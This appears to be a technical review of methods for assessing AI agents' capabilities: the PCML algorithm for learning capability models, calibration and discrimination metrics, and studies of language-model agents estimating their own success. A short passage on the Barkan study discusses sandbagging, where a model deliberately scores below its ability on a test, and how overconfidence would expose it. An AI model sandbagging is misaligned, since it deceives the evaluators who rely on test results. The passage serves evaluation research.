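QACE gives each command one precondition and one set of odds, which apply wherever the command can run. That suits a robot that refuses impossible commands. An agent that accepts goals will usually attempt something in any state, so PCML allows different effects under different conditions. Under the second rule, the robot leaves the door open, which would matter to a family that keeps the cat out of the bedroom. Under the third rule, the robot does something useful but never what the family asked for.

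### How PCML learns the rules

PCML starts with no capabilities and repeats most of the following steps until time runs out or 20 tests in a row reveal nothing new.

1. Let the simulator run through random actions, and turn each change in the user's vocabulary into a candidate intent. If the bedroom door opens, "the kitchen door becomes open" also becomes a candidate.
2. For each intent, group the starting states by the effects that the agent has produced from them.
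3. Build a pessimistic model, in which each group's rule applies only to the states the assessor has observed.
4. Build an optimistic model, in which each rule applies to every state that the data have not ruled out.
5. Search for a policy on which the two models disagree, and have the agent carry it out 25 times.
6. Add the results to the data, add any new intents, and rebuild both models.

Suppose the assessor has asked for a clean bedroom only when the door was open. When the vacuum's battery was charged, the robot sometimes cleaned the room and sometimes drained the battery. When the battery was flat, the robot recharged. These two starting states form two groups. The pessimistic model has no rule for a closed door, so it predicts that nothing will change. The optimistic model allows the effects of either group when the door is closed, because no observation contradicts them.

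A policy that has the robot close the door and then clean the bedroom would expose this difference between the models. When the robot carries it out, it often opens the door, cleans the room and leaves the door open, an effect that neither model included. The state with a charged vacuum and a closed door now gets its own group and rule. The two models' predictions now match for that state, but they still differ for the state with an uncharged vacuum and a closed door.

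PCML usually starts the next test from a state that the last one reached, favouring states with few records. To weight each state, it subtracts that state's number of records from the largest number among these states, then adds one. If the last test ended in states with 9, 4 and 1 records, the weights are 1, 6 and 9, so PCML picks the third state with probability 9/16. It returns to the simulator's original starting state if the test reached no new state or ended too far away.

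### Searching for a disagreement

The two models may make the same predictions for several steps before they diverge, so PCML treats choosing a test as a planning problem. At each step, the search chooses a known intent. Each model predicts the result, and the search earns a reward when the predictions differ.

PCML looks for good sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, the same family of algorithms that planned the routes in the VIP-escort experiments. The search spends most of its effort on promising sequences but also returns to options it has neglected. For each intent available in a state, it computes

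score = Q + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the estimated value of choosing that intent, N is the number of visits to the state, and n is the number of times the search has chosen the intent there. After 100 visits, an intent with an estimated value of 0.5 and 80 tries scores 0.84. One with an estimated value of 0.2 and only 5 tries scores 1.56, so the search tries it next. In the experiments, each search ran for 1,000 iterations and considered sequences of up to 20 intents.

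The exact version, PCML-E, tracks every state that is possible under each model, along with its probability. Its reward is the total variation between the two distributions. If the pessimistic model predicts that the bedroom will certainly stay dirty and the optimistic one gives it an 80% chance of becoming clean, the reward is 0.8. PCML-E stores each state as a string of ones and zeros to speed up the calculations, but the number of states it must track can still grow quickly.

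The sampled version, PCML-S, follows one possible state at a time. If the agent reached a state that only the optimistic model allows, the assessor could reject the pessimistic model immediately, so the search gives that state a reward of 1 and stops there. The search continues from states that both models allow. Because PCML-S plans from individual states, its policies can adapt to what has happened so far. However, it ignores some differences in probability. For example, it cannot distinguish two models that allow the same effects, even if one gives them odds of 90 to 10 and the other 10 to 90.

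### When the two models agree

Bramblett and colleagues first judge soundness and completeness against the recorded transitions, not against the agent's true behaviour. The pessimistic model is sound and complete. The optimistic model is complete but generally not sound, since it deliberately allows transitions that nobody has seen. (In the paper's first version, the wording of Theorem 1 calls the optimistic model sound, but the proof in the appendix establishes only that it is complete.)

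Every complete model lies between these two. If they coincide, only one account of which transitions are possible fits the data. If the vocabulary can describe the agent's true behaviour, a finite set of transitions is enough to make the two models coincide. The variational distance between the learned and true models then tends to zero as the number of runs approaches infinity.

Agreement between the models is limited evidence that they are accurate, because both are built from the same data. The models are certain to match the agent only if the assessor has seen every possible effect of every capability in every state. (Theorem 5 omits this condition, but its proof relies on it.) Suppose that the robot knocks over a vase in 2% of its attempts to clean the bedroom. The chance that it knocks over no vase in 25 attempts is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. In that case, the accident is impossible in both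 models.

PCML's search does little to correct such an omission, because it looks for disagreements between the models and does not deliberately return to a state where they agree. Bramblett and colleagues describe this as intended, since the algorithm prioritizes unseen transitions over repeats of known ones. Further tests may pass through the same state by chance, but they may still miss a rare accident.

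States reached late in a test also get fewer than 25 observations. If a policy reaches the closed bedroom door in a fifth of its runs, the assessor gets about five attempts at cleaning from there and can easily miss an effect ten times as common as the broken vase.

Leaving an effect out of a capability model implies that the agent doesn't produce it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it can't. They test a negative claim statistically against a chosen threshold. For the robot, 25 runs without a broken vase rule out only breakage rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. Readers of PCML's rules would therefore need to know how many runs support each one.

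An implementation should also keep separate counts for each starting state, as in the convergence proof. States in the same group have the same possible effects but may have different odds of each, so pooling their runs would blend those odds, just as QACE would blend the odds for cans and bowls.

### PCML against random exploration

Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with a baseline assessor that used the same learning method but chose its tests at random. Each test was a sequence of 30 capabilities that the agent carried out from the initial state. The agents ranged from conventional planning programs to robots controlled by small language models.

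To score a learned model, the researchers recorded a thousand episodes of the real agent, each a sequence of 10 to 30 capabilities. They simulated the same sequences with the learned model, then compared how often each next state followed in the two sets of data. The score is the average difference, a sampled form of variational distance, and lower is better.

| Test problem | What chooses the agent's actions | Result |
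|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, a small maze with keys and doors | GPT-4.1-mini | About 60% lower distance than random exploration, with PCML-S |
| SayCan, a simulated robot with blocks and a cup | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 20% lower, with PCML-S |
| Overcooked, a kitchen game | A policy trained by trial and error | About 60% lower, with PCML-E |
| Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem | A planning program | Random exploration needed 19 times as many capability executions to reach the same distance |
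| Rendered Blocksworld, with images of the blocks | Phi-4, a vision-language model | Early lead for PCML, then a plateau |

PCML's advantage was largest where random tests rarely reached the informative states. In the First Responders problem, the agent can reach several transitions only through particular sequences of capabilities. PCML consistently found these sequences, while the distance for random exploration stayed above 0.6. On SayCan, the agent behaved so erratically that even a well-chosen test produced less new information.

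These results support aiming tests at disagreements, but part of PCML's advantage may come from where its tests started. PCML could start a test from states it had reached earlier, whereas the random assessor always started from the initial state. A baseline that ran random tests with the same choice of starting states would show how much the search itself contributes. The researchers also repeated the learning process only five times for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked.

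The score gives equal weight to every distinct transition, so an effect that occurred once in the test data counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times. This is useful for an assessor who cares about rare side effects, but a lower average distance doesn't necessarily mean a better forecast of ordinary use. Even a perfect model would usually score slightly above zero, because both sets of frequencies come from random samples.

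A more serious limitation is that, before scoring, Bramblett and colleagues dropped every rule that failed to achieve its intent and every capability that they had never seen succeed. In the bedroom example, they would drop the rule for a vacuum with a flat battery, because the robot recharges without ever cleaning the room. Rules that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail would remain.

The published distances therefore don't show how accurately PCML predicts what an agent will do when it has no chance of success. The agent might harmlessly recharge, or it might break furniture while attempting the task. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs to know where it always fails and what it does there. The filter may also remove a real but unlikely ability. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time has a 21% chance of failing all 25 runs of a test, and unless it succeeded in another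 test, it would seem unable to do the task at all.

### What the learned models revealed

SayCan is a robot design in which a language model chooses from ready-made skills, such as picking up a block of a certain colour. The SayCan robot put a green block on top of a yellow one in about 6% of cases. In 40% of cases, it picked up the entire tower instead, and it also knocked blocks down or unstacked them. Bramblett and colleagues found that the robot's object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. A better language model might not solve that problem, because the error comes from the object detector.

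The MiniGrid agent had to move through a 7-by-7 grid with lava, two locked doors and a blue key. The user's vocabulary described the positions of the agent and the key only by quadrant. When the key was in the southwest and the agent started in the northwest, the agent got the key 80% of the time. When the agent started in the southwest, near the key, it failed. Most people would expect the opposite, and a tester who checked only the harder-looking case would probably have assumed that the easier-looking one worked too.

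The same agent reached the northwest quadrant only 10% of the time when that was its goal. On the way, it tended to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily. A record of successes and failures would not show this side effect, but PCML includes it in the description of the capability.

The learned model of a third agent, a planning program, revealed a preference. When the program had to put down block A, it always placed it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on block B. Both placements were possible when C was clear, and the program's way of breaking ties led it to choose C. A user who saw only cases where C was clear could easily conclude that the program couldn't put A on B. Bramblett and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish such preferences from real limits. Asking the program to put A on B would settle this case, but an assessor can't anticipate every alternative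 that an agent might be avoiding.

### Abilities that don't carry over to similar objects

In an earlier version of PCML, Bramblett and colleagues used descriptions with blanks for objects, as QACE does, but the resulting models scored poorly. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants but not others, even though the quadrants had the same connections to their neighbours. PCML therefore learns separate rules for specific objects and places.

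This requires much more testing. With four blocks, "put one block on another" becomes 12 separate intents, and with ten blocks it becomes 90. The number of starting states grows even faster, because each new true-or-false statement can double it. Three statements allow up to 8 states, and twenty allow up to about a million. The pessimistic model, which is PCML's final output, predicts success only in states that the assessor has observed.

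The 2023 work on random outcomes reported accurate descriptions with blanks, so whether such descriptions are safe to use depends on the agent. They suit a conventional planning program better than a language model whose behaviour can change with the wording or position of an object. Even a planning program may treat interchangeable blocks differently, as the preference for block C shows.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* distinguishes average performance across several environments from rule-like capabilities, which must hold in every case. A finite sample can certify average performance under some conditions, but testing a system from the outside can't in general certify a rule-like property of the whole system, even if the system belongs to a structured class such as logic circuits of limited size. An assessor who wants to skip the untested blocks therefore has to assume something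 about how the agent works.

### Beyond a fixed vocabulary

Like QACE, PCML depends on the vocabulary that people supply, so it can discover an unlisted ability only if that vocabulary can describe it. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune have one AI model propose tasks to probe the abilities of another model or of itself. This more open-ended approach doesn't need a fixed vocabulary, but the tasks alone don't provide the conditions and probabilities that PCML estimates.

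Bramblett and colleagues' paper was still a preprint in June 2026, and PCML seems to have no published extension or independent test. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) addresses a related problem. It starts the real environment and an agent's abstract model of it from matching states, applies the same actions to both, and looks for differences. The agent then revises its model and decides whether to accept each revision based on its task performance, its answers to questions about how the environment works, and the accuracy of its predictions. PCML chooses a test by comparing two models, whereas this method checks one model directly against the environment. Its tests can reveal when an agent scores well without an accurate account of why its actions work.

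*ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to turn raw records of what AI agents did into a smaller set of symbolic states, then learns a probabilistic model of how the agents move between them. In a case study of agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses, the learned models revealed loops, successful strategies, and points where the agents' next step depended on what they had found. Other language models could use these strategies in planning. But the method learns from what agents have already done, so any ability they never used would be missing from the model.

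## Checking a stated chance of success against what happened

An estimate may come from repeated runs, a simulation or a learned capability model, but the only way to check it is to compare it with what the agent then does. Israelsen and colleagues see this comparison of expected and actual outcomes as the basis of all competency evaluation, and warn that it is generally hard to tell whether a given assessment is correct. This is partly because each attempt shows only success or failure. An agent that states a 70% chance of success and then fails may still have been right, so an evaluator needs to compare many such statements with their results.

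### Calibration and discrimination

Let c be the stated chance of success and Y the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent is calibrated if, for every c that it states,

P(Y = 1 | stated chance c) = c

The usual measure sorts attempts into bins by stated chance and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b of the N attempts fall in bin b, c̄_b is their average stated chance, and ȳ_b is their success rate. Small bins produce gaps by luck alone. If an agent correctly states a 50% chance for each of ten attempts, its success rate in that bin will differ from 50% by 12 percentage points on average. With 100 attempts, the average gap is 4 points.

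Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. If c₊ is the estimate for a random success and c₋ the estimate for a random failure, then

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋)

Agents often state round numbers, which produces ties, so the half credit for ties matters. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives no credit for ties, so implementing it literally would give an agent that always states the same chance a score of 0 instead of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving a set of well-calibrated estimates would make them too low without changing the AUROC.

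### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², so lower is better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c = p. An agent therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. Statisticians call this property strict propriety. The average of |c − Y| lacks it and can favour overconfident estimates, as can the error count in the GLIB comparison.

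The meteorologist Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in 1973. Suppose the agent states the chance c_k in a share w_k of its attempts and succeeds in a fraction q_k of those. Their average score is (c_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). With ȳ as the overall success rate, the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) then gives

Brier = Σ w_k (c_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

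The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how much the success rate varies between attempts with different estimates. The last term, called uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that an agent beats that forecaster only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error.

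### The ceiling set by luck

Suppose an agent gets two tasks equally often, an easy one with a true success chance of 0.9 and a hard one with a chance of 0.3. Its overall success rate is 0.6, so the uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Agent | Says for easy task | Says for hard task | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
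| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Reversed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The informed agent's estimates are exactly right for both tasks, but its Brier score is still above 0 and its AUROC below 1. This is because the agent sometimes fails at the easy task and succeeds at the hard one, and no information available to it beforehand distinguishes those runs from the others. The constant agent is also calibrated, but it gives both tasks the same estimate, so an owner who could assign only one of them would have to pick at random.

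The reversed agent's average estimate is 0.6, the same as its success rate, so its overconfidence is zero even though both of its estimates are badly wrong. Its resolution is also as high as the informed agent's. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction and that a forecaster who is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the score differently, into calibration error, information the forecaster has lost, and irreducible variance. The irreducible part is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. The constant agent's other 0.09 is lost information, because it treats different tasks alike. Recalibration, which replaces each stated chance with the success rate observed for it on other data, would give the overconfident agent the same stated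 chances as the informed one. It can't help the constant agent, which gives both tasks the same number. How much variance is irreducible also depends on what the agent can observe, as with the café robot's battery voltage.

The ceiling varies between sets of tasks. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people with known risks of illness and scored those exact risks as forecasts. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks clustered around 50%, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1. The Brier score ranged from 0.23 to 0.10 across these cases. An AUROC of 0.67 can therefore mean perfect self-knowledge on one set of tasks and poor self-knowledge on another. Van Dalen adds that a tool with an AUROC above the ceiling must be inaccurate, but this holds only if no further information could make the risk estimates more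 precise.

Repeated runs let an evaluator estimate the best possible Brier score for an agent that knows only each task's chance of success. This score is the average of q(1 − q) over tasks, where q is a task's success rate. When each q is estimated from five runs, the average comes out 20% too low, because success rates measured from so few runs differ more between tasks than the true rates do. Multiplying the average by 5/4 corrects this.

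### Hard tasks and bad runs

An agent can get a high AUROC even if it can't tell which runs of the same task will fail. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine of the ten answers to one question are correct, and all ten get a confidence of 1. Only one of the ten answers to the other question is correct, and all ten get a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 for the 20 answers together but 0.5 for each question separately.

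Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the mixture as a formula. If λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs are of the same task, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUROC

For the informed agent, λ is 0.31, the within-task AUROC is 0.5, and the between-task AUROC is 0.95, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.81. If the evaluator runs each task only once, λ is zero, and even a perfect pooled score is no evidence that the agent can foresee which run of a task will fail. Repeating the runs makes the pooled score only slightly more informative about this. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, only about 1% of the pairs come from the same task, so the evaluator has to calculate the within-task AUROC separately.

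Bulut rebuilt a published test in which signals from the first few words of a language model's reasoning seemed to predict whether its answer would be correct. The signals had an AUROC of 0.849 across all problems, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than guessing. On another collection of 192,000 answers, a measure of problem difficulty that didn't use the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873.

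The right measure depends on the decision. An owner choosing which tasks to give the agent needs good between-task discrimination, while a supervisor deciding whether to interrupt a run needs good within-task discrimination. An estimate made before the run can't provide the latter if every run starts from the same conditions, because the agent has nothing yet to tell the runs apart.

Medical statisticians faced the same choice with patients from different hospitals. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) argue in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* that doctors deciding whom to treat within a hospital need to know how well a model ranks that hospital's patients. Their average score for this ranking across 35 centres ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted the centres, so an evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results.

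### Confidence that falls with every step

Some agents state their chance of success at every step. Evaluators often label each step with the final result of its run and then pool the steps, which can give a high score to an agent that only lowers its estimate as steps pass. Suppose that successful runs end after 10 steps and failed runs continue to a limit of 50. An agent that can't tell which runs will succeed starts every run with the same estimate and lowers it by one point per step. Four-fifths of the steps in failed runs come after step 10, so their estimates are lower than any in a successful run. The other fifth have the same estimates as the steps in successful runs, so ranking them is no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but it is only 0.5 when runs are compared at any one of the first 10 steps.

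The countdown is informative, since a supervisor could rightly give up on a run at step 30, but a clock would provide the same information. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared a language-model agent's stated confidence with the step count in a simulated household. Over all steps, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.740, while the step count alone reached 0.817. Over the first three steps, the step count dropped to 0.499 and the agent's confidence only to 0.689. When Hathidara compared only runs of the same task at the same step, the agent's AUROC was 0.633, so it had some foresight, but less than the pooled figure implies. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) leaves step counts out of its estimator because they predict failure for spurious reasons.

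The timing of an estimate also matters because later estimates can draw on more of the result. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence stated at the last step of a run, when an agent has already seen most of it. The paper also compares estimates at fixed percentages of each run's length, but that length is known only after the run ends.

Another baseline is the base rate, a constant forecast of the overall success rate. It shows how much of a good Brier score comes from knowing only that success is rare. Training lowered the Brier score of Hathidara's agent from 0.250 to about 0.05. But only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so always forecasting 5% would also have scored about 0.05.

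An outside predictor, which sees the task but not the agent's run, shows how well success can be predicted just by recognising difficult tasks. Bulut's predictor used the human difficulty rating, the topic and simple features of the text, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding early signals from the model's own reasoning raised this to 0.85. The interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.17, which is no evidence of a gain but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

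### Checking a whole predicted distribution

An agent that predicts an outcome distribution states a chance for each possible outcome. The café robot, for example, predicts a separate chance of clearing none, one, two or all three of its items. For each number of items, an evaluator can check calibration by comparing the stated chances with how often the robot cleared that number over many runs.

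The Brier score extends to several outcomes by adding up the squared errors for all of them, but it ignores their order. Suppose the robot clears all three items. A forecast split evenly between two and three items gets the same score as one split evenly between zero and three. The ranked probability score instead adds up the squared errors in the chances of clearing at most zero, at most one and at most two items. The first forecast, which came closer, then scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.75, where lower is better.

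The log score is −ln of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. It suits evaluators who worry that the agent has overlooked possible accidents, because the score becomes infinite when an outcome occurs that the agent gave zero probability. For example, a capability model that leaves out broken vases would get an infinite score the first time a vase broke.

For a quantity such as delivery time, the evaluator can record, for each real delivery, the share of simulated deliveries that were faster. If the predictions are calibrated, about 10% of these shares will fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Too many shares near both 0 and 1 mean the predicted spread is too narrow. An agent that predicts the same long-run distribution for every delivery can pass this check, so the evaluator also needs a proper score and a baseline.

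Israelsen and colleagues compute their indicator from a simulated distribution, which an evaluator can check against actual outcomes. The indicator itself isn't a probability, so an evaluator can't compare it with a success rate.

### A validation protocol

1. Define success and record the estimate before the run starts, or at a step chosen in advance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* asks agents for their confidence after they finish, which tests their judgement of completed work.
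2. Run each task several times. Only tasks with both successes and failures contribute to the within-task AUROC, and five runs of a task with a 0.9 chance of success include a failure only 41% of the time. Just 20 of Hathidara's 128 tasks had mixed results for the untrained agent.
3. Audit a random sample of the success labels without looking at the estimates. If the grader wrongly fails a tenth of all successes, an agent that correctly states 90% will appear to succeed 81% of the time. In one customer-service test, 24 of 50 tasks had errors, and measured calibration improved markedly when the researchers removed them. Checking only the confident failures would bias the audit in the agent's favour.
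4. Calculate the calibration error, the Brier score, and the pooled, between-task and within-task AUROC. For estimates made during a run, compare runs at the same step.
5. Calculate the same measures for the base rate, the step count and an outside predictor, fitting any predictor on other tasks.
6. Find intervals by resampling whole tasks. Draw as many tasks as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, keep all runs of each, and recalculate every measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values give the interval. Resampling single steps makes it too narrow, because all steps in a run share one result.

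## Asking language-model agents to predict their own success

An agent built on a language model can state its chance of success when asked. Researchers call this answer verbal confidence. It is the easiest estimate to obtain because it needs no trial runs, simulator or vocabulary of true-or-false statements. But while the doughnut truck computes its forecast by counting outcomes in a model of the world, a language model produces a percentage the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the agent's success rate.

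Researchers disagree about how useful such estimates are. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, cite some studies that found signs of self-monitoring in language models and others that found the models far from giving useful confidence judgements. In much of this research, models rate answers they have already given, whereas an advance estimate is made while the agent can still decide not to try.

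### Before the first attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of success before attempting a task. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming problems. The researchers showed the model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked it to reply only with its percentage chance of succeeding in a single attempt. They also warned it that a later failure would be very costly. Separately, they had the model attempt the task and checked the result.

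They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its percentage, which would then no longer be a prediction. Switching it off makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary use.

Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to those they went on to solve. The more capable Llama and GPT models were no better than the less capable ones at estimating their success rates or ranking tasks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in general capability, and ranking seemed to improve too. However, most Claude models ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

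The study did not compare the models with people, because paying programmers to attempt long coding tasks would be expensive. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models ranked questions about as well as people or better.

### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each received nine contract offers in a row, each to write a piece of code. The model earned $1 if the code passed its tests, lost $1 if it failed, and lost nothing by declining. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. All earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

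The contracts came from 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit these two groups. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts at each position were solvable. On average, a model breaks even if it accepts every contract or declines every contract, and earns 50 cents per contract if it predicts perfectly which ones it can solve.

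The models responded differently to experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. From the fifth contract on, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average stated chance of success stayed above the true rate of 50%.

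Sonnet 3.5 became more profitable without getting better at ranking tasks. Its estimates already contained useful information, but at first it accepted too many contracts to profit from it. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract offered is (a − b)/2 dollars. In a constructed example, a model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones earns 7.5 cents per contract offered. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents, and it can do this without changing how it ranks the tasks.

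Two features of the design weaken this as evidence of self-knowledge. First, the prompt told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more judicious afterwards, so part of the change may come from following that instruction. Second, each contract was one that either all the models or none of them could solve, so a model could do well by recognising generally difficult tasks, without any information about its own particular strengths. The remaining 676 tasks, which some models solved and others failed, would have tested whether the models had that information.

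### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their stated chances of success. They grouped the offers by how much money the model had and found the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. For all models, these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The researchers conclude that the models choose approximately rationally and lose money because their estimates are too high.

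They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At the threshold t, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, this means

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

which can be rearranged to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t)/t) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

With a threshold of 0.7, each extra dollar is worth 43% as much as the one before. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

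The second formula also implies that u rises with wealth for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so models cannot fail the part of the rationality test that checks for this rise. Barkan and colleagues nevertheless count the rise in every model's u as evidence of rationality. The match between decisions and thresholds is better evidence, with two reservations. A model that accepts 95% of contracts would match a very low threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever its estimates were. The models also gave the estimate and the decision in a single line of text, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

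A model that accepts only contracts for which it states a chance of success above 80% may be risk-averse, or its decisions may partly correct for estimates that are too high. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Overconfidence would also interfere with sandbagging, deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions, predicts it can solve 90%, and aims to score 45%. If it deliberately fails a random half of the questions it predicts it can solve, it scores 30%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

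### Confidence after every tool call

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from open-source Python projects, but excluded one issue because of a technical problem. The agent had to change the project's code so that hidden tests would pass. It could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. If it finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward so that each step included every task and simply counting down the steps couldn't inflate the score.

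They tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. They expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with a task, but for most models the estimates didn't. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning were the only models significantly better at ranking tasks after submission than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

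The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which helped at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Several ranked tasks much better again when they reflected on the submitted work.

### When a "failure" is a correct fix

Some of those attempts may have been wrongly counted as failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the audited tasks seriously flawed.

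In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working fix with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention. One task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.

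About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If an agent had fixed all of them correctly and the tests had rejected every fix, its true success rate would be 16 percentage points higher than measured, and its overconfidence 16 points lower. This is an extreme case, because flawed tests also reject wrong fixes. But Barkan and colleagues asked the agents how likely they were to resolve the issue, which isn't quite the same as passing hidden tests with unstated requirements.

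Wrong labels also make an agent's ranking look worse than it is. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 300 of 500 tasks, but 82 of the 200 labeled failures are correct fixes with estimates like those of its other successes. If its AUROC for separating real successes from real failures is 0.80, the measured AUROC will be about 0.68 (0.59 × 0.80 + 0.41 × 0.50), because 41% of the labeled failures are correct fixes that the estimates can't separate from the passes.

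These errors can't explain why the Sonnet models' average confidence rose during a task, because the labels stay the same from step to step. They might explain part of the later decline in ranking. An agent that sees its fix working should become more confident, and if a flawed test then rejects the fix, that confidence counts against it. Recalculating the results without the flawed tasks would show whether this happened.

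The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions, so the models had seen this material in training. On such tasks, a model's chance of success depends partly on what it has memorised, and its estimates may be of little use for predicting its success on new software.

### Judging the finished patch

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after a task. They sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change an average of 107 lines in about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but not run code or tests.

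- Before the task, it saw the description and the original code.
- During the task, it saw the first agent's progress at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the task, it saw the finished patch, which is the proposed change to the code.
- In a variant of the last design, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

Each cell below gives the average stated chance of success, followed by the AUROC.

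| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (succeeded on 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| At 25% of steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| At 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| At 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, search for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

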